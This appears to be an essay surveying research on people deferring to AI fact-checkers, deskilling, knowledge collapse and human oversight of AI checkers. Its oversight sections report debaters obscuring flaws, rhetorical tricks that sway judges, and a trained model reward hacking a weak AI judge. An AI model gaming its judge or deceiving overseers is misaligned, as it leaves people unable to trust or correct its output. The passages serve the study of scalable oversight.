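Pilots, doctors and soldiers deferred to automated systems long before chatbots. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained that people have limited attention and skip independent checks mostly when they have a lot else to think about. This fits fairly well with the idea that people defer when checking takes too much effort. So does a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which participants labelling data with AI help corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. But participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes, even though a favourable view does not make the AI's mistakes less frequent.

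### Whether people trust a machine more than a person

People might defer more readily to a machine than to a person because it seems neutral. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Penn State University, tested this on 291 American adults. Participants saw six headlines as social-media posts, with labels saying that a fact-checker had judged them false. The fact-checker was an AI system for some participants and a human for others. The label cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

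Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. McVerry (2026) explains in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, the university's account of the work, that two stereotypes cancelled out. People assumed that machines were objective and accurate, but also that they lacked human judgement. They thought AI was better at spotting telltale wording, and humans better at piecing together evidence from several sources. People preferred some explanation to none. Explanations that cited evidence were easier to understand, but also more likely to remind people that a machine lacks human judgement.

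The average may hide differences between groups. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports two large experiments in the United States and Britain, run during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both. These results suggest that people trust a machine roughly as much as a human fact-checker before it has shown them any track record, not that they are in awe of machines. The second step of the worry requires little more than that trust.

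### People who follow wrong verdicts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an early experiment on AI fact-checks, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw fact-checks by humans, one saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and one could press a button to reveal ChatGPT's. The experiment measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's produced no significant change.

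ChatGPT was a poor checker. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but of the 20 true ones it labelled only 3 true, 4 false and 13 unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates its accuracy as 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. Participants should not have deferred to it, but to some extent they did. When it labelled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When it labelled a false headline unsure, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean that the story could be true.

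About half of the people who had a button to request the machine's verdict used it for nearly every headline, and the other half used it for about 7 or 8 of the 40. The verdict was free and on the same screen, so this counts against the idea that people will ask a machine about everything once they can.

A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a much better checker. It gave 705 Americans a chatbot that ran on GPT 5.1 and searched the web. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot about the headlines and rated them again. The chatbot had left-leaning and right-leaning versions, and it labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version.

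| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's wrong verdicts on true headlines shifted people's judgments about as far as its correct ones. This is the best support here for the second step of the worry, because participants could ask as many questions as they liked and the chatbot cited its sources. But participants resisted a little when it called a false headline true. The chatbot's political leaning made surprisingly little difference to how far their judgments shifted, though when participants in the second study could choose a version, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

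It is harder to say how much of this was over-reliance. People have good reason to give some weight to a chatbot that is right nearly nine times in ten, and moving one point on a five-point scale is well short of blind acceptance. A change in the rating also doesn't show whether someone weighed the evidence the chatbot cited or just accepted its answer.

Experts can be misled as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI's estimate 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Still, the experts abandoned a correct judgement in only about 7% of all assessments.

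Two other findings bear more directly on whether people stop checking. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI, and did worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when paid for accuracy. But the experimenters had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. If the AI had usually been right, giving its answer would often have been better than saying "I don't know."

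### People who ignore good ones

There is also a good deal of evidence that people don't defer enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the most detailed, from a two-stage fact-checking experiment run in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading model, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of a further $20.

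Participants got 73.5% of their answers right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. Their own judgment helped on some statements and hurt on others. When the AI gave a statement about a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed it. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had agreed with it.

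Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated 50–50, as the cost condition implies they should. This supports the second step. But participants in the second stage still reported using outside sources for 63% of statements when they could see the AI's assessment, compared with about 69% when they couldn't. On statements where the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer.

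The reason was mainly overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own findings would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Professionals seem to make the opposite mistake. An earlier study of radiologists found that they gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). This may be because experts know their own abilities and distrust outsiders, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are fairly open to advice.

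Both mistakes make people less accurate when they work with a machine that is better than they are at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came from tasks where the AI was better than the person. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's help scored 69%. In the same experimenters' test with pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's help scored 90%. People who are good at a task can apparently also tell when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

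Most of those systems predate chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the human audits were small, so the figures may contain errors. The experiments also vary a great deal. Still, medical trials point in a similar direction. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

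### The policy that works best

In their second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five ways of dividing the work. About 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's assessment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Nothing about the single statement | 74.7% |
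| AI if confident, otherwise people | The exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The best policy was to let it settle the claims it was confident about and give people the rest, along with its assessment, so people and the AI both contributed, but on different claims. Showing people the assessment made little difference because it contained little information about the claims they were given.

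In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model that summer. Sol alone, with web access, scored 86.4%. If people saw its assessments and made every decision, accuracy would be 83.0%, so by the override formula their interventions would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. The best division of labour would reach 86.7%, and the share of statements that went to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. These predictions assume that people would treat Sol's assessments as they treated GPT-4o's in 2024. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that 12 were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label.

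Because the people in this experiment didn't defer too much, the best policy takes most decisions away from them. A newspaper or benefits office that cared only about accuracy would have reason to do the same with its staff, even if they were willing to examine every claim. The staff would then never see the claims that the machine was confident about but got wrong.

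## What delegated checking does to skill and shared knowledge

Staff who no longer examine claims also stop practicing how to do it. The third step of the worry is that they then lose the ability to check, and that newcomers never acquire it. The most discussed evidence that people lose this skill comes from hospitals, and some of the best evidence on newcomers comes from programmers.

### Doctors who used AI on some days and not others

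During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

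The study was observational, so other changes over the same months could explain the result. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the records don't include how long they spent looking. The largest fall also came at the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, as one would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

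Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less often than they had without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working unaided in those trials had already got worse. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the six-point fall wasn't due to lost skill. The known differences between the patients don't settle which explanation is right. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but it included more men, which should raise it, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

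A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients, this final rate was no different from the first.

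Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI in the last phase, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. It would then be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability. This is plausible, since skills built over decades are unlikely to disappear in three months. The AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may hardly have relied on it.

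The evidence that experts lose skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even reported, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who had trained with detection AI did better work later, though the study followed only six doctors.

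### Programmers learning something new

The evidence about learners is stronger because it comes from randomised trials. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, says the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers and had 35 minutes to build two features. About half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

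The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
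| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find errors and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The last row comes closest to delegated checking, and these people learned least and took longest. But the groups were tiny, and nobody assigned participants to them, so people who were struggling may have asked for more help with errors. The top score comes from only two people. Comparing the upper three rows with the lower three is safer. The seven people who asked only about concepts made many errors and fixed them on their own, and the people without AI probably learned by fixing errors too. The quiz came minutes after the task, so the trial didn't measure how much anyone would remember a year later.

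School mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised with or without a tutor based on GPT-4. Those with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. The paper also describes a trial in which the AI did the checking instead. It judged and guided 968 people's attempts as they practised communicating with empathy, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

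That last result matters because people got better at their own task, communicating, even though an AI system did the checking. An AI system that marks a person's work after she has done it seems to help her learn. If her work is itself checking, as it is for an auditor or a fact-checker, the same arrangement would have her reach a verdict before seeing the system's. That takes longer than accepting the system's verdict, so an employer who wants quick results has little reason to arrange it.

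### The road to Larissa

Until now, losing a skill by relying on a machine has meant doing worse without the machine. If the machine is always available, it is less clear what a person lacks when she has a true belief but doesn't know why it is true.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide who has never been to Larissa but has the right opinion about the road will lead a traveller there as well as a guide who has made the trip. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge above correct opinion. Socrates answers that opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. A person ties down an opinion by working out why it is true.

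Anyone who relies on a reliable checker is in the position of the second guide. Suppose it correctly tells the voter that her fire service has shrunk by a fifth. She can act on that as well as any expert could. But if the council reopens a station, she has to ask again, while someone who knows that the fifth was a count of firefighters can work out whether the figure still holds. Asking again takes little effort, so for single facts this is a weak objection to deferring. The objection is stronger when she has to combine facts, or notice that two verdicts she has accepted can't both be true, because she then needs to understand why a claim is true and what would make it false. A verdict doesn't give her that understanding, though an explanation might, but only if she works through it, as the programmers in the top row did.

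When one person doesn't understand something, somebody else often does. Hardwig couldn't give the evidence for relativity, but physicists could. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use answers that work without anyone knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. Refusing it for that reason would have been foolish, and Zittrain agrees that the debt is often worth taking on.

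The problems with relying on unexplained answers appear later. People can use a theory to work out where it should stop applying, but an unexplained answer can fail without warning when conditions change. Unexplained answers also interact. Ten drugs that nobody understands can be combined in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. Without a theory, doctors learn which pairs are harmful by seeing patients fall ill. Zittrain proposes that society keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones to explain first.

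Ordinary fact-checking produces few results that people can't explain, because anyone can read sources such as council minutes. Machines that predict from patterns nobody can put into words produce many more, for example when they forecast which patients will survive the year. If people checked such forecasts only by asking another machine, they could be confident in thousands of results without being able to explain any of them.

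### A model of knowledge collapse

Most people who put effort into finding an explanation do it for their own reasons. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants her own system to work. If she then posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, strangers can use it for years. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how shared knowledge arises as a by-product of such private effort, and how AI advice would affect it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results follow from assumptions, not data.

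People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as their symptoms. General knowledge is the same for everyone. Knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge, since a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease he doesn't understand.

A person who studies a question learns about her own case, which benefits her directly, and about the subject in general. The general knowledge joins a common stock that the next generation inherits, but her contribution is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study.

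The stock goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Let X be the precision of general knowledge today, with higher numbers better. The next generation inherits X′, given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + kNe) + D,

where e is the effort each person puts into learning, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, k is how much a unit of effort adds, and D is how fast the world changes. With D at 0.1, a stock of 5 falls to 3.3 after one generation without study and to 2.5 after two. To hold it at 5, each generation has to add another 5.

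AI is treated here as a source of advice about a person's own case. The more accurate the advice, the less she gains by studying, so she studies less. This is a reasonable choice, and her own decisions improve. But when people study less, the next generation inherits less shared knowledge. Study then becomes less rewarding for them too, because knowing one's symptoms precisely is little use when the disease is poorly understood, so they study even less.

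Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for learning. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. This value comes from comparing how fast the effort people choose and the effort needed to maintain the stock fall when the stock is already small. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 3, the effort people choose falls only to about 35% of its previous level, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to about an eighth, and the stock shrinks again.

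Below 4, general knowledge never disappears entirely, but it settles at a lower level as the AI gets better. Above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and past a certain accuracy no amount is enough. As the AI crosses that line, the long-run level of knowledge can drop suddenly to zero.

In both cases, a moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than no AI, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off in the long run. In the model, helping people pool what they learn is always beneficial because it raises N. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making the AI's advice less precise. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre that issued the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI that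 gives tailored advice, which would let the stock of shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

Pooling is a better recommendation than capping accuracy. A cap would give patients worse advice than the machine could offer, for the benefit of people not yet born, and it would be hard to set. Where collapse is possible and very many people share knowledge, the best accuracy under the formulas is between 80% and 100% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level and overshot by a quarter could cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

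No regulator could do the calculation today, because nobody has measured the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is already doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's part in designing new proteins. When they extend the model to let AI add to the stock of general knowledge, some of that knowledge survives the collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and each generation vanishes as the next arrives. Real generations overlap, and some people like solving problems whatever the reward, so knowledge might be harder to destroy than the model implies.

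Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues point to research that attributes the fall to programmers' move to AI tools. They also report less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings show that people are contributing less to public sites, but not that anyone knows less. Some of the missing posts may be questions that Stack Overflow had already answered many times.

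The model is about personal advice, but an automatic checker can answer privately or publicly. When it answers the voter privately, she learns less and nobody else learns anything. A sourced note under the post reaches everyone who reads the post, which is closer to the pooling that works better in the model.

### A hundred and one voters

In the collapse model, a group loses knowledge because its members study less. A group's judgment can also get worse even when every member's judgment improves.

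Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. On average, about 71 of them vote correctly. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer do, which happens about once in 77,000 such votes. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

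If everyone instead copies a checker that is right 95% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. But all 101 votes are now the same, so the majority is also right 95% of the time. Its error rate rises from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 20.

The group becomes less accurate even if only some of its members copy the checker. If 51 of the 101 people copy it, its verdict always wins. If only 20 do, and the other 81 vote as before, the majority is wrong about once in 300 votes. That error rate is much lower than the checker's alone, but much higher than the group's was without the checker.

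The checker's answer is still useful. When judgments are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Those odds are 19 to 1 for the checker and 7 to 3 for a voter, so the checker should count for about three and a half votes, but copying gives it 101. Appeals to individual good sense won't fix this, because each person who copies the checker improves her own chance of being right.

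The majority's accuracy depends heavily on voters judging independently, which real voters don't do, because they read the same newspapers and believe the same rumours. If a popular rumour cuts everyone's chance of being right to 40% on one question in ten, and that chance is a little over 73% on the other nine, each person is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority is now wrong on nearly all the questions with a rumour, so it is right only about 90% of the time. This group would do better to copy the checker. So would people who know little about the subject, because when voters are each right less than half the time, their majority is right less often than any one of them.

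So the loss is greatest for groups whose members know different things, such as a panel of specialists or residents of different neighbourhoods. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, which models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and pass them back. In the model, replacing several local or specialised systems with a single global one worsened learning about at least one subject. A group can easily protect itself by having members write down their own answers before anyone consults the AI, provided they still take care over those answers.

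### Calculators and reference books

The usual reply is that earlier technologies raised similar fears. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Calculators replaced most long division, and printed tables and then computers replaced much mental arithmetic. Few people want either skill back. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* treats the long record of such warnings as evidence against the collapse model.

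The reply is right about many skills, provided that the machine's answers are dependable for reasons somebody understands, people don't need the skill to learn or do something else, and practising it adds nothing to what others know. Long division meets all three conditions, including the last, because people dividing by hand wouldn't discover anything new about numbers. Spelling, remembering telephone numbers and looking up the date of a treaty also meet them, and much routine fact-checking, such as finding where a photograph first appeared, probably does too.

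Even arithmetic can be delegated only in part. Schools still teach it, partly because a person with no feel for numbers won't notice when she has typed an extra zero. Reference books replaced much memorising, but a reader still had to find the right entry and decide whether it applied to her case.

Debugging fails the second test. A programmer who can't find errors will have trouble designing a system that avoids them, and she can't supervise an AI system that writes code. Diagnosing an unfamiliar disease fails the third, since doctors who puzzle over strange cases are among the people who discover new diseases. Judging whether evidence supports a conclusion probably fails all three. AI systems still make mistakes at it that nobody can fully explain, people rely on it in almost all their other thinking, and their disagreements over it are one way a community finds its errors.

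## Whether people can oversee the system that does the checking

The best reply to the worry about asking and obeying is that a checking machine makes errors too, and somebody has to find them. People have to decide how much evidence a claim needs before the machine may label it supported. They also have to test the machine, correct it when it fails, and answer for the harm when it misleads someone. Making checking easier doesn't remove any of these jobs, and it may add to them, since there are more verdicts to answer for. On this view, automation shifts people from doing the checking themselves, such as by reading council minutes, to supervising the systems that do it.

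In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), a paper about AI in general, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. Factory work changed in a similar way, and much of it now consists of monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive the change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. But they don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person usually ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and actions that people can undo.

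Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. In the model, the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Verification therefore becomes the scarce resource. People earn a living by deciding what machines should do, confirming that they did it, and accepting liability if they didn't. The cost of verifying a task is

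w·t/S,

where w is the expert's wage, S is her experience and t is the time before the outcome becomes known. Other things being equal, a decision that takes ten years to prove itself costs 3,650 times as much to verify as one that takes a day. Reading the two might take equally long, but the expert who signs off on the first accepts ten years of risk. This formula is an assumption, and nobody has measured how closely real costs follow it.

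Expert verification can be a scarce, well-paid skill and still employ few people. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for it where failures are expensive to the firm, as in medicine or finance, and to skip it where the harm is spread in small amounts across many people outside the firm. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts who correct a machine produce the training data that lets it replace them. Fewer people may also become experts if machines take over the junior work that people learn from.

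*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a simpler objection. When machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work, and it isn't clear where they would go if machines took over that too. Overseeing a checker is brain work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, except in a few areas such as chess. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled count against this, since people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone. But most of those people were deciding single cases, whereas an overseer has to find out how often the system is wrong, and about what.

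### What a clean sample shows

If a machine issues more verdicts than anyone can read, an overseer can check a random sample of them. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate were 1%, a clean sample would turn up about 5% of the time, so she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But it could easily be 0.5%, since a clean sample would then turn up more than one time in five.

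As a general rule, if n checks find no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 checks with no errors. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours, while 30,000 take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Even then, a checker that issues ten million verdicts a day could still make almost a thousand errors in that day.

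These calculations assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half, the limit doubles, so 300 clean checks put the error rate below 2%. If she can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, no number of checks will reveal it. For example, an auditor who doesn't read Turkish could approve any number of wrong translations from it. Her employer can measure how many errors she misses by adding wrong verdicts to the ones she checks, but this only tests for kinds of error that somebody already knows about.

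A random sample also gives an average, which can hide errors that occur together. A checker with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 might make all its mistakes about a single drug, so everyone who asks about that drug gets a wrong answer. Errors can also cluster in time. If the developer updates the model in April, the auditor can no longer learn much from a sample taken in March. People who profit from a false claim can reword it until the checker accepts it. If each wording has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, a program that tries 10,000 wordings will succeed about 63% of the time.

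Sampling therefore works best on a mediocre checker, whose errors are common and easy to recognise.

### Two systems argue and a person judges

The auditor needs help to see errors that are beyond her understanding. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check unaided. One prominent method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge decides which is right, and developers can use the decision to train the systems.

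Suppose a checker reports that a voter's fire service has shrunk by a fifth. A second system objects that the count leaves out forty part-time firefighters. The first replies that those firefighters left in March, and the second points to a payroll record showing that the city paid them in April. The voter can settle this by reading one line of the payroll instead of the whole budget.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge would need to read to settle a debate between two systems. One system writes down every step of a computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s elementary steps, she needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For about a billion steps, that is 33 bits, of which 30 identify the disputed step and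 three give its result and two inputs. The mathematical proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake in checking the step.

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real systems by breaking an easy question into parts so difficult that its honest opponent can't find the flaw, even if both sides know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules to deal with it. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. The prover must then pick a probability that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument hides a flaw that neither side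 can find, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show which of them is unreasonable.

The drawback is that the new rules guarantee a win only for arguments that hold up when the probabilities of their steps change slightly, so a correct argument can still lose. For example, an argument with twenty independent steps has an 82% chance of being right if each step is 99% likely, but only a 36% chance if each is 95% likely. The paper is also an example of how hard it is to check difficult work, since an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed.

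### How well people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. They recruited 507 participants for a series of experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half to begin with a mistaken belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

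A coin toss would score 50%, so debate helped these people a good deal, but they were still wrong about two times in five. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with lone advisers that were better at arguing, and became less accurate as a result. The adviser in such experiments typically defends the wrong answer half the time, which a good checker would not do. But a single general checker is like the lone adviser in that nobody argues against it.

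Debate works only if the judge responds to the evidence and ignores the style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to name the culprit in short detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so other debates may be less distorted. But if developers reward whichever debater wins, they will also reward tricks that work.

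In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained an AI system to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI system as the judge. Without a critic, the system learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the system's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers would have brought it to 77.3%. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words.

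It's unclear whether the judge should be a person. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for humans. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people, and sometimes made them worse. But when the researchers hadn't given them mistaken beliefs, two of those AI judges were right about 85% of the time before the debate. If accuracy were all that mattered, AI could replace people as judges too.

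Oversight also gets harder as the supervised system improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Marchal and colleagues warn that human review of AI systems' contributions to knowledge may become obsolete.

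### Reviewers who can't keep up

Programmers have long reviewed one another's code, and many now review code written by AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company reached the goal in ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

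| Share of proposed changes with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Her capacity for careful review apparently stayed the same, and the extra changes got a quick approval or an automated review.

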